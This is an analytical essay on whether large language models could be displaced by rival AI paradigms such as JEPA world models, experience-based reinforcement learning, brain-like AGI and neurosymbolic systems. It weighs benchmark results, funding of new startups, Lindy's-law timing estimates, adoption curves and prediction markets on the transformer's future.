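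The games, video and robotics industries could fund world models for years. But Odyssey's success would be little evidence about whether JEPA works, since LeCun's main claim is that predicting every detail, as Odyssey's models try to do, is the wrong approach.

### Silver and Sutton's learning from experience

A reinforcement-learning program, called an agent, tries to maximize the expected value of

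r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Human examples don't appear in the formula, so human ability sets no ceiling. Silver thinks that LLMs do have such a ceiling because they depend on human knowledge. He calls human data "a kind of fossil fuel" in City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, and compares systems that learn for themselves to a renewable one.

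In a 2025 paper on what they call the "Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn mainly from their own experience and to keep adapting over months or years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. Today's LLMs mostly stop learning after release. The agents would also have world models to predict the results of their actions, so the proposal overlaps with LeCun's.

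The best evidence for Silver's view comes from the board game Go, which provides one of the clearest cases in AI of an initially weaker method winning. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues trained one network on the games of human experts and another, with the same architecture, only on games against itself. The network that learned from people was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours. After three days, the self-taught program won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

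Go suits this method unusually well because its rules provide a perfect simulator and a clear winner. The program played 4.9 million games in those three days. If each had been a one-hour task in the real world, they would have taken about 560 years. It is also hard to define a reward for something like a good business plan, whose results may take years to appear.

Even some games have been too hard to learn from scratch. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top level of human play at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, first learned to imitate recordings of human games and only then improved through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that three of the researchers who built AlphaStar with Silver have joined his startup, Ineffable Intelligence. The company plans to train its agents in simulated environments, so its progress probably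 depends on how much of the world it can simulate well.

### Byrnes's brain-like AGI

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" and that LLMs lack it. In his view, developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. His evidence that something better exists is the human cortex, which has about 100 million similar repeating units. He thinks it starts out as a mostly uniform learning algorithm with random settings. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. Evolution changed little between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us, yet humans with this same design invented farming, science and rockets.

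His example of what LLMs can't do is to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He thinks they never will, whatever developers add to them, but says he won't argue for that belief in the essay.

Byrnes also expects the new kind of AI to reach human level after training on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that LLMs used in 2022. PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹, which a card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in a little under ten months. His two figures are therefore consistent, but both depend on his opinions about what the brain computes.

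No system of this kind exists to test. Byrnes calls the existing simulations of the cortex "unimpressive toy models" with no practical uses, and he acknowledges that decades of work and billions of dollars have not revealed how the cortex works. The brain shows that a better learning algorithm is possible, at least for learning from little data, but not that anyone is close to finding it. Even a short program can be very hard to discover. Byrnes makes a similar point by comparing the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics whose proof might turn out to be simple. Because his approach has not yielded even a weak product, it also has no niche market whose customers could pay for its improvement.

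### Marcus's symbols and networks

Marcus has made much the same criticism of neural networks since the 1990s. In one early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it output 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. A symbolic program with the rule "output = x, for any x" would copy every number correctly. LLMs copy such numbers easily, but Marcus thinks they still fail in a similar way on problems unlike those in their training.

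AlphaGeometry (Trinh and colleagues, 2024) combines a symbolic program with a small neural language model to solve geometry problems. The symbolic program derives everything it can from the facts of a problem. If that doesn't produce a proof, the language model suggests adding a point or line to the diagram, and the symbolic program tries again. The full system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the symbolic program alone solved 14. The best earlier program solved 10, and GPT-4 solved none.

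These figures bear on whether a combined system keeps or displaces the LLM. AlphaGeometry needed both parts to solve 25 problems, so it was a hybrid. But its language model was hardly an LLM in the usual sense, because it had only about 150 million parameters and learned from 100 million computer-generated examples instead of human text.

Systems that combine neural networks with formal proofs started ahead of LLMs at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but LLMs overtook them within a year. In 2024, two such systems from DeepMind scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, and took up to three days on a single problem. In 2025, experimental LLMs from Google and OpenAI each scored 35, writing their proofs in ordinary language within the time limit for students. Google's result was official, while OpenAI had former medalists grade its answers.

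Neurosymbolic systems still have an advantage in tasks that require certainty, such as checking a proof or a chip design. But LLMs can now write and run programs and use proof checkers, which Marcus regards as support for his view. If he is right, his idea may already be succeeding by becoming part of LLM systems.

### Whether these are lower attacks

The argument from precedent concerns challengers that are weaker on the main measure, better on another, and improving faster. It is hard to say whether any of the four fits that description:

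| Approach | Shared test with LLMs | Result | Possible advantage | Improving faster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | Spotting impossible events in video | Ahead in early 2025 on easy clips; mostly near chance on harder ones | Robot planning, cheaper output | Unknown |
| Learning from experience alone | None outside games | None | No dependence on human data | Unknown |
| Brain-like AGI | None | None | Far less computation, if Byrnes is right | Unknown |
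| Symbols and networks | Olympiad mathematics | Ahead in 2024, behind in 2025 | Proofs that a program can check | No, over that year |

The challengers scored higher than LLMs at first on the tests given to both. These tests were narrow, though, and nobody has shown that JEPA or an agent trained purely by experience can do the writing, programming and office work that most people pay to use LLMs for. The crossing formula requires the size of the initial gap and both rates of improvement. None of these is available for this comparison, so the precedents can't be checked against these cases.

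A challenger's progress in its own niche may also not carry over to the work LLMs do. Improvements to small disk drives for desktop computers made them more competitive in the market for larger drives, but getting better at moving cups does not help a robot write legal memos. A world model could still displace LLMs by learning language on top of physics, as children do, but that would be a new ability rather than an improvement in what it already does. Alternatively, physical work could become the larger market for AI, and LLMs might then no longer be the most widely used AI, even without getting worse at their present jobs.

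### The record of language models

LLMs have meanwhile improved very quickly on tests intended to be hard for them. ARC-AGI-3 gives a program unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by a leading model was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-grade mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set in September 2026.

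One common explanation of such gains is that LLMs no longer only imitate. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1. The company gave an existing LLM hard problems, then trained it to do more of whatever had led to right answers and less of whatever had led to wrong ones. Carlini sees little fundamental difference between this and the self-play behind Silver's game programs. DeepSeek reported that this training raised the score of one version, which had not first been trained on worked solutions, from 15.6% to 71% on an American mathematics contest.

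Others have questioned whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given a hundred or more. If a model finds a solution 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. Reinforcement learning might raise the 2% to 60% without enabling the model to do anything it couldn't already do. But Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a model for much longer and found that it could solve some problems that the original failed at every attempt.

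Newer results make it look less likely that LLMs only imitate. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If most of the manuscripts are correct, imitation doesn't keep these systems below the level of research mathematics. That would support Silver's view that experience is valuable, but it wouldn't help his startup much, since LLM developers already use experience. His claim that AI is better off without human data remains untested outside games and similar problems.

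Critics reply that benchmarks suit language models. A benchmark task usually fits into a prompt, takes hours at most and has an answer that a program can grade. Much human work involves learning a job over months and acting on goals that nobody has stated precisely. Developers can also train on problems that resemble the test. These complaints are reasonable but explain some scores better than others. Skeptics of LLMs designed ARC around tasks that memorized answers wouldn't help with, and LLMs still improved on them within months.

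The Astra result also shows how much can depend on the software around a model. The model's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 63% to 99.9% with features OpenAI designed to manage what it keeps in its context. A critic could say that the software compensates for a model that can't learn as it works, though a defender could answer that users don't care whether the memory is in the model or the software.

### Steady improvement by the wrong method

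Some critics think that LLMs are improving at the wrong thing, and strong scores would not refute them. Carlini discusses a well-known version of this view, which compares LLMs to towers or hot-air balloons built to reach the moon. Taller towers get closer every year, and switching to balloons gets much closer still, but neither will ever get there, and the eventual answer is a rocket.

Carlini once believed this himself. He now objects that known physical laws explain why towers and balloons can't reach the moon, whereas nobody has found such a law for LLMs. People have instead proposed lines that LLMs supposedly can't cross. Carlini lists four: learning from a few examples, producing something better than the training data, reasoning for more than a fixed number of steps, and creating new knowledge. In March 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, he judged that LLMs had already partly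 crossed the first three. The mathematics manuscripts suggest they are now crossing the fourth. He asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name a line in advance and change their mind if LLMs cross it.

There could still be a limit, even though no known law sets one. Carlini suspected that something fundamental would get in the way, though he didn't know what, and he thought that human-level AI in three years and a five-year plateau were both possible. The history of lithography gives both sides reason for caution, since engineers repeatedly misjudged its limit, but it did eventually need a different kind of light.

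In a June 2026 update to his post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), Byrnes says he regrets using the word "plateau". He now argues that LLMs might keep improving at many things but always be bad at others that matter a great deal. He points out that each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before it, but that chess programs aren't going to take over the world. On a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, they would stay at 50% however good their chess became.

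This version is more plausible than the tower argument because continued progress doesn't contradict it. It is also harder to test, since whenever LLMs acquire a missing ability, a critic can point to another. The billion-dollar company is a better test than most because Byrnes named it in advance. But it is so demanding that LLMs could take over most office work long before passing it, and that would matter more to whether they are displaced.

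### Who would bring a successor

Byrnes and Alexander disagree about where a new paradigm would come from. Byrnes expects it to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish openly. He thinks it will need so little computation that tens of thousands of people or groups could train it once the method is known. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander instead expects it to come from the established laboratories. He thinks that once scaling stalls, they could quickly devote huge amounts of computation to a proposal they already have. Established firms made about half of the weak attacks that Sood and Tellis counted, so the general record doesn't settle the disagreement.

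A third possibility, between these two, is a new company with a famous founder and about a billion dollars. These are some of the main ones:

| Company | Approach | Money | Public results or products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | JEPA | $1.03 billion raised in March 2026, at $3.5 billion before the investment | Still in research, with no product plans announced |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion raised in April 2026, at about $5 billion | No product announced |
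| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | Generated 3D worlds | $1 billion raised in February 2026; AMD plans to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares | Marble, for making scenes that users can explore |
| Odyssey (Oliver Cameron and Jeff Hawke) | Generated interactive video | $310 million raised in June 2026 | Odyssey-3, in public preview |

AMI Labs started with about a dozen employees in four cities, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. Chief executive Alexandre LeBrun warned investors not to expect a quick product because the company "starts with fundamental research", according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. AMI expects its first uses to be in factories and hospitals, according to Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026), and Nabla, a maker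 of software for doctors that LeBrun co-founded and still chairs, will get early access to its research. Months later, AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat still said only that the company would discuss its work when it was ready, as Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports.

A billion dollars can fund a small research group for years without customers, which most weak technologies in the past couldn't count on. But the incumbent has far more. Anthropic had a market value of $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to the newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*. That is about 300 times Ineffable's valuation.

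The amount of computation a successor needs may decide who builds it. If Byrnes is right that a single graphics card is enough, an established laboratory's data centers give it no advantage, and a small group could finish before anyone copies its work. Silver's company seems to expect to need far more. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has chosen Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's newest chips. Google and Nvidia have also invested in the company, so both would profit if reinforcement learning displaced LLMs.

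There is some evidence against Alexander's assumption that the laboratories have suitable proposals and people who can develop them. Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found a company that works on continuous learning. He says such basic research is no longer possible at a company as commercial as OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Kahn also describes a wave of prominent researchers leaving Google DeepMind. Their former employers may keep the written proposals but lose the people who know how to make them work.

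Established companies could still buy or copy what they need. Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner’s Curse* compares how firms responded to the iPhone. Microsoft and Nokia had dominated the previous generation of devices and assumed that their dominance would help them in the next. Microsoft delayed putting Office on the iPhone while it pushed its own phones, and Nokia refused to adopt Google's Android. Google and Samsung readily copied Apple and did well. An AI laboratory could probably adapt more easily than Nokia, because a new training method can often run on chips the laboratory already owns and doesn't need thousands of outside developers to write apps for it. Google also already has a world model, Genie 3, which was generating explorable worlds at 24 frames a second in 2025.

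If a new method needs a lot of computation, Alexander's forecast therefore seems more likely than Byrnes's, though the laboratories may have to buy the method from a startup. But his forecast also depends on scaling stalling visibly. If LLMs behave like Byrnes's chess programs, their scores will keep rising while they still lack some important ability, and the laboratories will have no obvious moment to switch. Newcomers would have their best chance then, if their investors are patient enough.

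## How long displacement takes

How long those investors must wait depends on four intervals. The first ends when somebody has the idea for the new paradigm. The second ends when developers have made it competitive, meaning that it at least comes close to the incumbent on a test that users care about. The third ends when it overtakes the incumbent in performance, and the fourth when most users have switched.

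The stages of displacement can differ greatly in length. Neural translation took 17 years to become competitive, then passed the best phrase-based system within about a month. Extreme ultraviolet lithography took more than thirty years to get from the laboratory to the factory. Today's challengers are at different stages. Hybrid language models have already passed comparable transformers on some tests. LeCun's design has existed since 2022 but can't yet compete at office work, and nobody has discovered the algorithm that Byrnes expects.

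Forecasters who seem to disagree about timing are often estimating the time to different events. Alexander estimates when someone will make the next big discovery, while Byrnes estimates when a new kind of AI will have surpassed people. Two researchers made a well-known bet about when another architecture will overtake transformers. Someone could expect the discovery within five years and widespread use in twenty without contradiction.

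### Lindy's law

For the first interval, Alexander relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommends it as the default when people are truly ignorant about a process. His example is a geyser with a sign saying that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about it has little reason to wait for an eruption that afternoon.

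The usual derivation needs one assumption. Suppose a process lasts T years in total, and we come across it at a random moment, when its age is a. The fraction of its life that has passed, a/T, is then equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The process will last more than t further years if T is greater than a + t, or in other words if a/T is less than a/(a + t). Since all values of the fraction are equally likely, the probability of this is

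P(more than t further years) = a/(a + t).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. This formula gives a 75% (9/12) chance of going three more years without an equally important advance, and a 50% chance of going nine more. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander therefore gives a 25% chance of such an advance within three years and expects it in about nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates from 2010, the formula gives a 25% chance within a little over five years and a 50% chance within sixteen.

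The curve leaves a 10% chance that the wait will last at least another 81 years, and its mean is infinite, so nine years can only be the median. In Alexander's version of the law, a process will continue "on average" for about as long as it already has. If "average" refers to the mean, a different form of Lindy's law fits better, in which a process of age a has a probability of (a/(a + t))² of lasting another t years. The mean remaining time is then exactly a, or nine years for the transformer, but the chance of displacement reaches 25% after 1.4 years and 50% after 3.7. Nothing in the history of AI clearly favors one form over the other.

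The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people mostly wait until a technology is prominent to ask what will replace it. If they tend to ask roughly halfway through its life, the median is still nine years, but the chance of a change within three years is much lower than 25%. AI researchers also aren't truly ignorant, since they know that LLMs are still improving, which makes a replacement less urgent, and that several well-funded groups are looking for one anyway.

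Other technologies provide a rough check on Alexander's formula. In the seven markets that Sood and Tellis studied, an incumbent technology lost its lead in performance about once every 19 to 34 years, or a 25% to 41% chance per decade. The formula gives 38% per decade for deep learning and 53% for the transformer. These figures should be somewhat higher than the historical ones, because they estimate the chance of a discovery, which comes before a new technology overtakes the incumbent and doesn't always lead to that. So the formula gives reasonable results over a decade, though this is weak support for its estimates over three or five years.

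### Which landmark to count from

Alexander lists several landmarks on the way to today's LLMs. Each could serve as the starting date, and the forecast for 2026 depends heavily on which one we use:

| Landmark | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a comparable advance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots refined by human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years |
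| Transformer and LLM, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

These forecasts are compatible because they concern advances of different sizes. Another advance the size of reasoning models could easily leave LLMs in place, as reasoning models did. Someone who dates the current paradigm from 2024 therefore gets a median of two years, but that figure shouldn't be read as the time left for LLMs.

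Alexander also chose his landmarks with hindsight. Sasha Rush, a Cornell Tech researcher who wrote a popular guide to the transformer, says in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast that the transformer's value for translation was obvious right away, but he doesn't think he could have foreseen how important it would become to the rest of machine learning. If an equally important idea appeared in 2024, it might still look like a minor improvement to one application, and the first interval would already be over.

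The gaps between the landmarks shrink from 43 years to seven, then five, then two. Progress may have sped up, but small advances are also easier to mistake for landmarks when they are recent.

Discoveries may become harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Alexander answers that fields also gain researchers over time, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI will increasingly help them, he regards the estimate from Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

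We can test this roughly by measuring the paradigm's age in research effort instead of years. Suppose effort has grown by 20% a year since 2017 and continues to do so. The next 3.2 years would then contain as much effort as the last nine, so the median wait would fall from nine years to 3.2. If a given amount of effort now achieves only a fifth of what it used to, the median goes back up to about nine. At that rate of growth, Alexander's upper bound holds as long as discoveries have become less than about five times harder, but nobody has a good measurement of how much harder they have become.

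Having more researchers will speed up displacement only if enough of them look for alternatives. In *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold about the transformer's future, one trader stopped betting against the transformer after deciding that researchers would mostly give up searching for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

AI assistance probably shortens the second interval more than the first. Coding tools clearly help people test an idea they already have. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects LLMs to help researchers discover the next paradigm only in the way that search engines and programming libraries do. If he is wrong and LLMs can invent a better paradigm by themselves, they will presumably already match human researchers, so a successor would be less necessary.

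### Byrnes's 5 to 25 years

Byrnes gave his estimate of "probably 5 to 25 years" in June 2025, without using a formula. To readers who think five years is too soon, he points out that LLMs didn't exist in 2018 and GPT-4 came out in 2023. Part of that time was spent building huge data centers and training a large pool of experts, and he thinks neither will delay the next paradigm. Deep learning as a whole was still a minor research area in 2012.

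He tells readers who think 25 years is too long that people can take decades to find even a simple solution, so he doesn't rule out 2050. He also doubts that anyone will get there in under five years, given where researchers are now and how fast they have been moving. He doesn't completely exclude anything, and he usually qualifies his estimates with "who knows".

The GPT-4 example leaves out the first interval. By 2018 researchers had been using attention in translation for almost four years, and they had trained neural networks to predict text for much longer. The example shows how quickly developers can improve a method that already works, but nobody has yet found the algorithm that Byrnes has in mind. He thinks the later intervals will be very short, with the new AI going from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most about two years, so nearly all of his 5 to 25 years is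 for discovery and early development.

Deep learning was 15 years old in 2025, so Alexander's formula would have given a comparable advance a 25% chance of arriving within five years and a 63% chance within 25, which leaves about 38% for the years between. Byrnes says "probably" for that same range, so he is claiming to know more than someone who relies on Lindy's law. His *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* makes a more modest argument, that 10 or 20 years is enough time for researchers to invent, refine and scale up techniques that don't exist today, so nobody should be confident that they won't.

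One reply to Byrnes is that LLMs are the main reason people expect AGI soon. If LLMs turn out to be a dead end, that reason disappears, and their failure doesn't bring an alternative any closer. Neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its learning algorithm. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, sees "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years. One reason Bouchard gives for doubt is that about three quarters of AI experts don't think scaling up LLMs will lead to AGI.

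The failure of one method doesn't produce another. Interest in expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s, and neural networks didn't take over computer vision until 2012. A failure of LLMs would free a lot of researchers to look for something else, but it might also drive away the investors who pay them. Still, this doesn't justify putting the probability of early displacement close to zero. If nobody knows how long a discovery will take, a sensible estimate covers a wide range of times, including some chance of a short wait.

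### Whether existing data centers would help

Alexander expects a new paradigm to scale faster than LLMs did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he says developers spent most of that time scaling up. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, a leading laboratory could quickly give it enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. The first commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* agrees that developers could scale up a new method fairly fast, especially if the data centers built for LLMs were still around.

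Scaling up the current paradigm took a large increase in computation. Vaswani and colleagues used about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train their large translation model in 2017. GPT-4, trained mostly in 2022, took 2 × 10²⁵, or almost 900,000 times as many, according to an estimate that Byrnes cites. A data center with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could now match GPT-4's total in about six days.

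But developers spent some of those five years learning rather than building. Alexander's own list has refinement by human feedback as a separate landmark in 2022, and ChatGPT depended on it. A new method would need similar discoveries. Developers would also have to train progressively larger models to find problems that appear only at scale, like the weak reasoning that MiniMax found in its hybrid. Existing data centers make each attempt faster but don't reduce the number needed.

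Data centers would help some challengers much more than others. A hybrid or a diffusion language model can use the same chips and text as an ordinary LLM. A program that learns from experience in the real world has to wait for the results of its actions, however many chips it has.

The companies that own the data centers also need them to serve customers and train the next LLM, so a large experiment with a new method would take capacity from that work. Rush said in 2022 that anyone training a very large model has to plan years ahead and will therefore avoid major changes. Alexander likewise expects laboratories not to risk much on alternatives while LLMs keep improving. The saving he describes would therefore come mainly after LLMs had stalled. Until then, a new method might be ready for a large test long before anyone was willing to run one.

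### The Fisher-Pry curve

The best-known model of the fourth interval comes from *A Simple Substitution Model of Technological Change* (1971), by John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric. They assumed that a new product gains share slowly at first, because few people use it, and slowly at the end, because few people are left to switch. If f is its share of total use, then

df/dt = bf(1 − f), which gives ln(f/(1 − f)) = b(t − t₅₀),

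where b is a constant and t₅₀ is the time at which the share reaches 50%. The graph of f is S-shaped, like Foster's, but it shows share of use over time instead of performance against effort. Because the logarithm on the left follows a straight line, a forecaster can draw the line through a few early observations and extend it.

If a new technology's share follows a logistic curve with annual growth rate b, it takes ln(81)/b years, or about 4.4/b, to rise from 10% to 90%. In Fisher and Pry's examples, this ranged from less than ten years, when detergent replaced soap, to nearly sixty, when synthetic fibers replaced natural ones.

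Suppose a new kind of model grows from 1% of all AI use to 5% in two years. If its share follows a logistic curve, the growth rate b is about 0.83 per year, and the model would reach 50% after another 3.6 years and 90% after 6.2. But early shares are hard to measure. If the first figure was really 2%, b is only 0.47, and the model would take another 6.2 years to reach 50% and almost 11 to reach 90%.

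The curve can't show whether a challenger will win, because Fisher and Pry assumed that once a new product had a few percent of the market, it would go on to take the rest. That assumption is often wrong for challengers like gallium arsenide, which stayed in a niche. The model also treats every gain for the new product as a loss for the old one, so it fits poorly when many customers use both.

A new architecture could spread quickly, because a company can replace the model behind its chatbot without its customers doing anything. Transformers took over machine translation research within about a year. Replacing LLMs as a class could take much longer, especially if the successor required building and installing robots.

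A forecast of displacement in use has to include the time needed after the discovery. In 2026, Alexander's formula gives a 53% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within ten years. If the three later intervals take four years in total, the discovery has to come within six years, which has a 40% chance. If they take eight years, it has to come within two, and the chance falls to 18%. Treating these figures as chances of displacement assumes that the new idea goes on to win.

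### The transformer wager and the prediction markets

Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, bet Rush that a "Transformer-like" model would still be the best at "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" when 2027 begins, according to Manifold, which has a market that follows the wager.

Rush had become interested in S4, a state-space model that preceded Mamba, and he wanted to support researchers who might find something radically new on a small budget. He had also just prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that nothing important in their basic structure had. But by October 2022, with more than four years to go, he told the CS224U podcast that he expected to lose. One reason was that large models have to be planned so far ahead. He also thought chipmakers would design their hardware around transformers, which would make anything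 else harder to try.

It isn't clear what counts as "Transformer-like". On the podcast, Rush was unsure about a diffusion model made mostly of transformer parts and said he would have to ask Frankle. A Manifold user reports asking Rush about mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, and being told that they count if the experts are transformers. Someone else asked about hybrids such as Jamba and was told that a model could include other components and still count, provided that these weren't breakthroughs in their own right, as Jamba's Mamba layers arguably are.

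A hybrid could therefore make the bet hard to settle. If any use of attention is enough, Frankle wins even if three quarters of the leading model's layers are recurrent. Rush could win if most of the layers must use attention, even when the leading model can't work without attention. The companies with the strongest models also publish few details of their architectures, so outsiders may not know which kind of model leads.

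Two users of the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred and elifland, wrote a question for the same date, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024). It leaves out the wager's word "like", which should make a yes less likely, because some transformer-like models aren't transformers. Yet forecasters gave it a 98% chance in November 2025, while traders on Manifold gave the wager's version only 64% in April 2026.

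Wording can't easily explain a difference in that direction. Both numbers are probably not very reliable. Only 19 people had made a forecast on Metaculus, and Manifold's traders have little to gain from correcting a wrong price because they bet play money and must wait months for the result.

Other questions draw the line in different places:

- Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* required a change as large as the one from recurrent networks to transformers. Anything still recognizable as a modified transformer counted as a transformer, and so did a result too close to call.
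- Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* accepts a major fusion of a transformer with something else, or a diffusion language model, as long as it is significantly better than earlier LLMs. A mixture of experts isn't enough.
- Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* defines "transformer-like" by a list of required parts, including self-attention, and the person who wrote the question decides which model is best.
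- Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* covers vision and time series as well as language, and looks at adoption as well as benchmark scores.

| Question | Chance that the transformer keeps its place | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wager, January 2027 (Manifold) | 56%, later 64% | August 2025, April 2026 |
| "Transformer models", January 2027 (Metaculus) | 72%, later 98% | October 2024, November 2025 |
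| No change as big as the last one, by 2026 (Manifold) | 68%, later 97% | December 2024, December 2025 |
| No significant advance in architecture by the end of 2026 (Manifold) | 73% | April 2026 |
| Best multimodal model, end of 2027 (Manifold) | 63% | October 2025 |
| Dominance across most fields, to the end of 2027 (Manifold) | 85% | April 2026 |

The same successful hybrid could count as a significant advance in the fourth row and as no change in the third. The last two rows come from ten and six traders respectively, so the difference between them means very little.

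All of these questions are about architecture, but a world model or a reinforcement-learning agent could displace LLMs while still using a transformer. The closest thing to a forecast about other paradigms is Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark*, which is about the system that will lead that mathematics test before 2027. In April 2026, its traders gave a 90% chance that the leader would be based on a transformer and a 10% chance that it would be based on symbolic AI.

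In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 28% chance that transformers would lose the lead by 2027, close to the 24% from Alexander's formula for Lindy's law. By November 2025 they had lowered it to 2%, while the formula would still have given 12%. The formula ignores evidence from current training runs. If a challenger were only a year from overtaking transformers, it should already look strong in somebody's large training runs. A challenger ten years from taking the lead would leave much less evidence now, so we can infer little about the 2030s from the forecasters' confidence about 2027.

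## Whether a new paradigm would overtake gradually or suddenly

If another approach displaces LLMs, the best available AI may still improve gradually. People who expect a sudden leap sometimes confuse continuity in design with continuity in performance. Design is continuous when each new system is a small modification of an earlier one, and performance is continuous when the best available result rises without jumping, whichever technology achieves it.

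The size of a design change doesn't determine how sudden its effects are. Ice machines were a new technology, not an improvement on icehouses, but the first ice plant in New Orleans lowered the price of ice there without making it collapse. Conversely, adding one more layer of uranium to a large enough pile is a tiny change in design, but it can make a nuclear chain reaction self-sustaining.

### Why a crossing can leave no jump

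Suppose everyone uses whichever technology is better at the time. If I(t) is the incumbent's performance and C(t) the challenger's, the best available performance is the larger of the two:

best(t) = max(I(t), C(t)).

In the earlier example, a challenger starts at a tenth of the incumbent's level and improves by 60% a year, while the incumbent improves by 20%. The best available performance grows by 20% a year for the first 8 years, until the challenger catches up, and by 60% a year after that. The two technologies are equal at the crossing, so the best available performance does not jump. On a logarithmic chart, its line becomes about 2.6 times as steep.

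This assumes that people adopt the challenger as soon as it is slightly better. If they ignore it for d years after the crossing, the best performance in use jumps when they finally switch, by a factor of

((1 + c)/(1 + i))^d,

where c and i are again the yearly improvements of the challenger and the incumbent. Two years of neglect in this example gives a jump of 78%, or about three years of progress at the old rate.

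Secrecy can cause such a delay. The public saw nothing of the atomic bomb until it worked, and AI companies sometimes hold back a model for months, as OpenAI did with the one behind its mathematics manuscripts. Lack of money can also cause a delay. If nobody pays to train a large version of a new method, the first one may come long after the method could have taken the lead, and it may be far ahead when it appears.

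A very fast challenger can look sudden even if people are paying attention to it. If it improves tenfold a year, someone who tests its best system every six months will find it three times as good each time. The incumbent, improving 20% a year, would need more than six years to make the same gain. The challenger's improvement would be continuous, but people outside the laboratory would have little time to react.

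### Ruthenis and Kwa

Ruthenis predicts in *A Bear Case* that someone will find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone will be dead within a year. In the comments he argued that new technologies seldom come from improving the best existing one. Nobody invented the car by breeding horses, the refrigerator by modifying cold cellars, or the spacecraft by modifying airplanes. Inventors can combine ideas from unrelated fields, whereas evolution has to move in small steps because every organism along the way must survive. Ruthenis expects AGI to come from a line of research that is currently out of favor.

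Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, agreed that successors often don't descend from the technology they replace, but disputed that they cause sudden jumps in performance. Of Ruthenis's three examples, he thought only rockets had caused one. Cars in 1910 were only a little better than horses, and he guessed that the speed of long-distance travel in the United States improved less than twice as fast after cars as before, since roads, ships and railways were already getting better. The first refrigerating machines were poor, and some contaminated the ice with ammonia.

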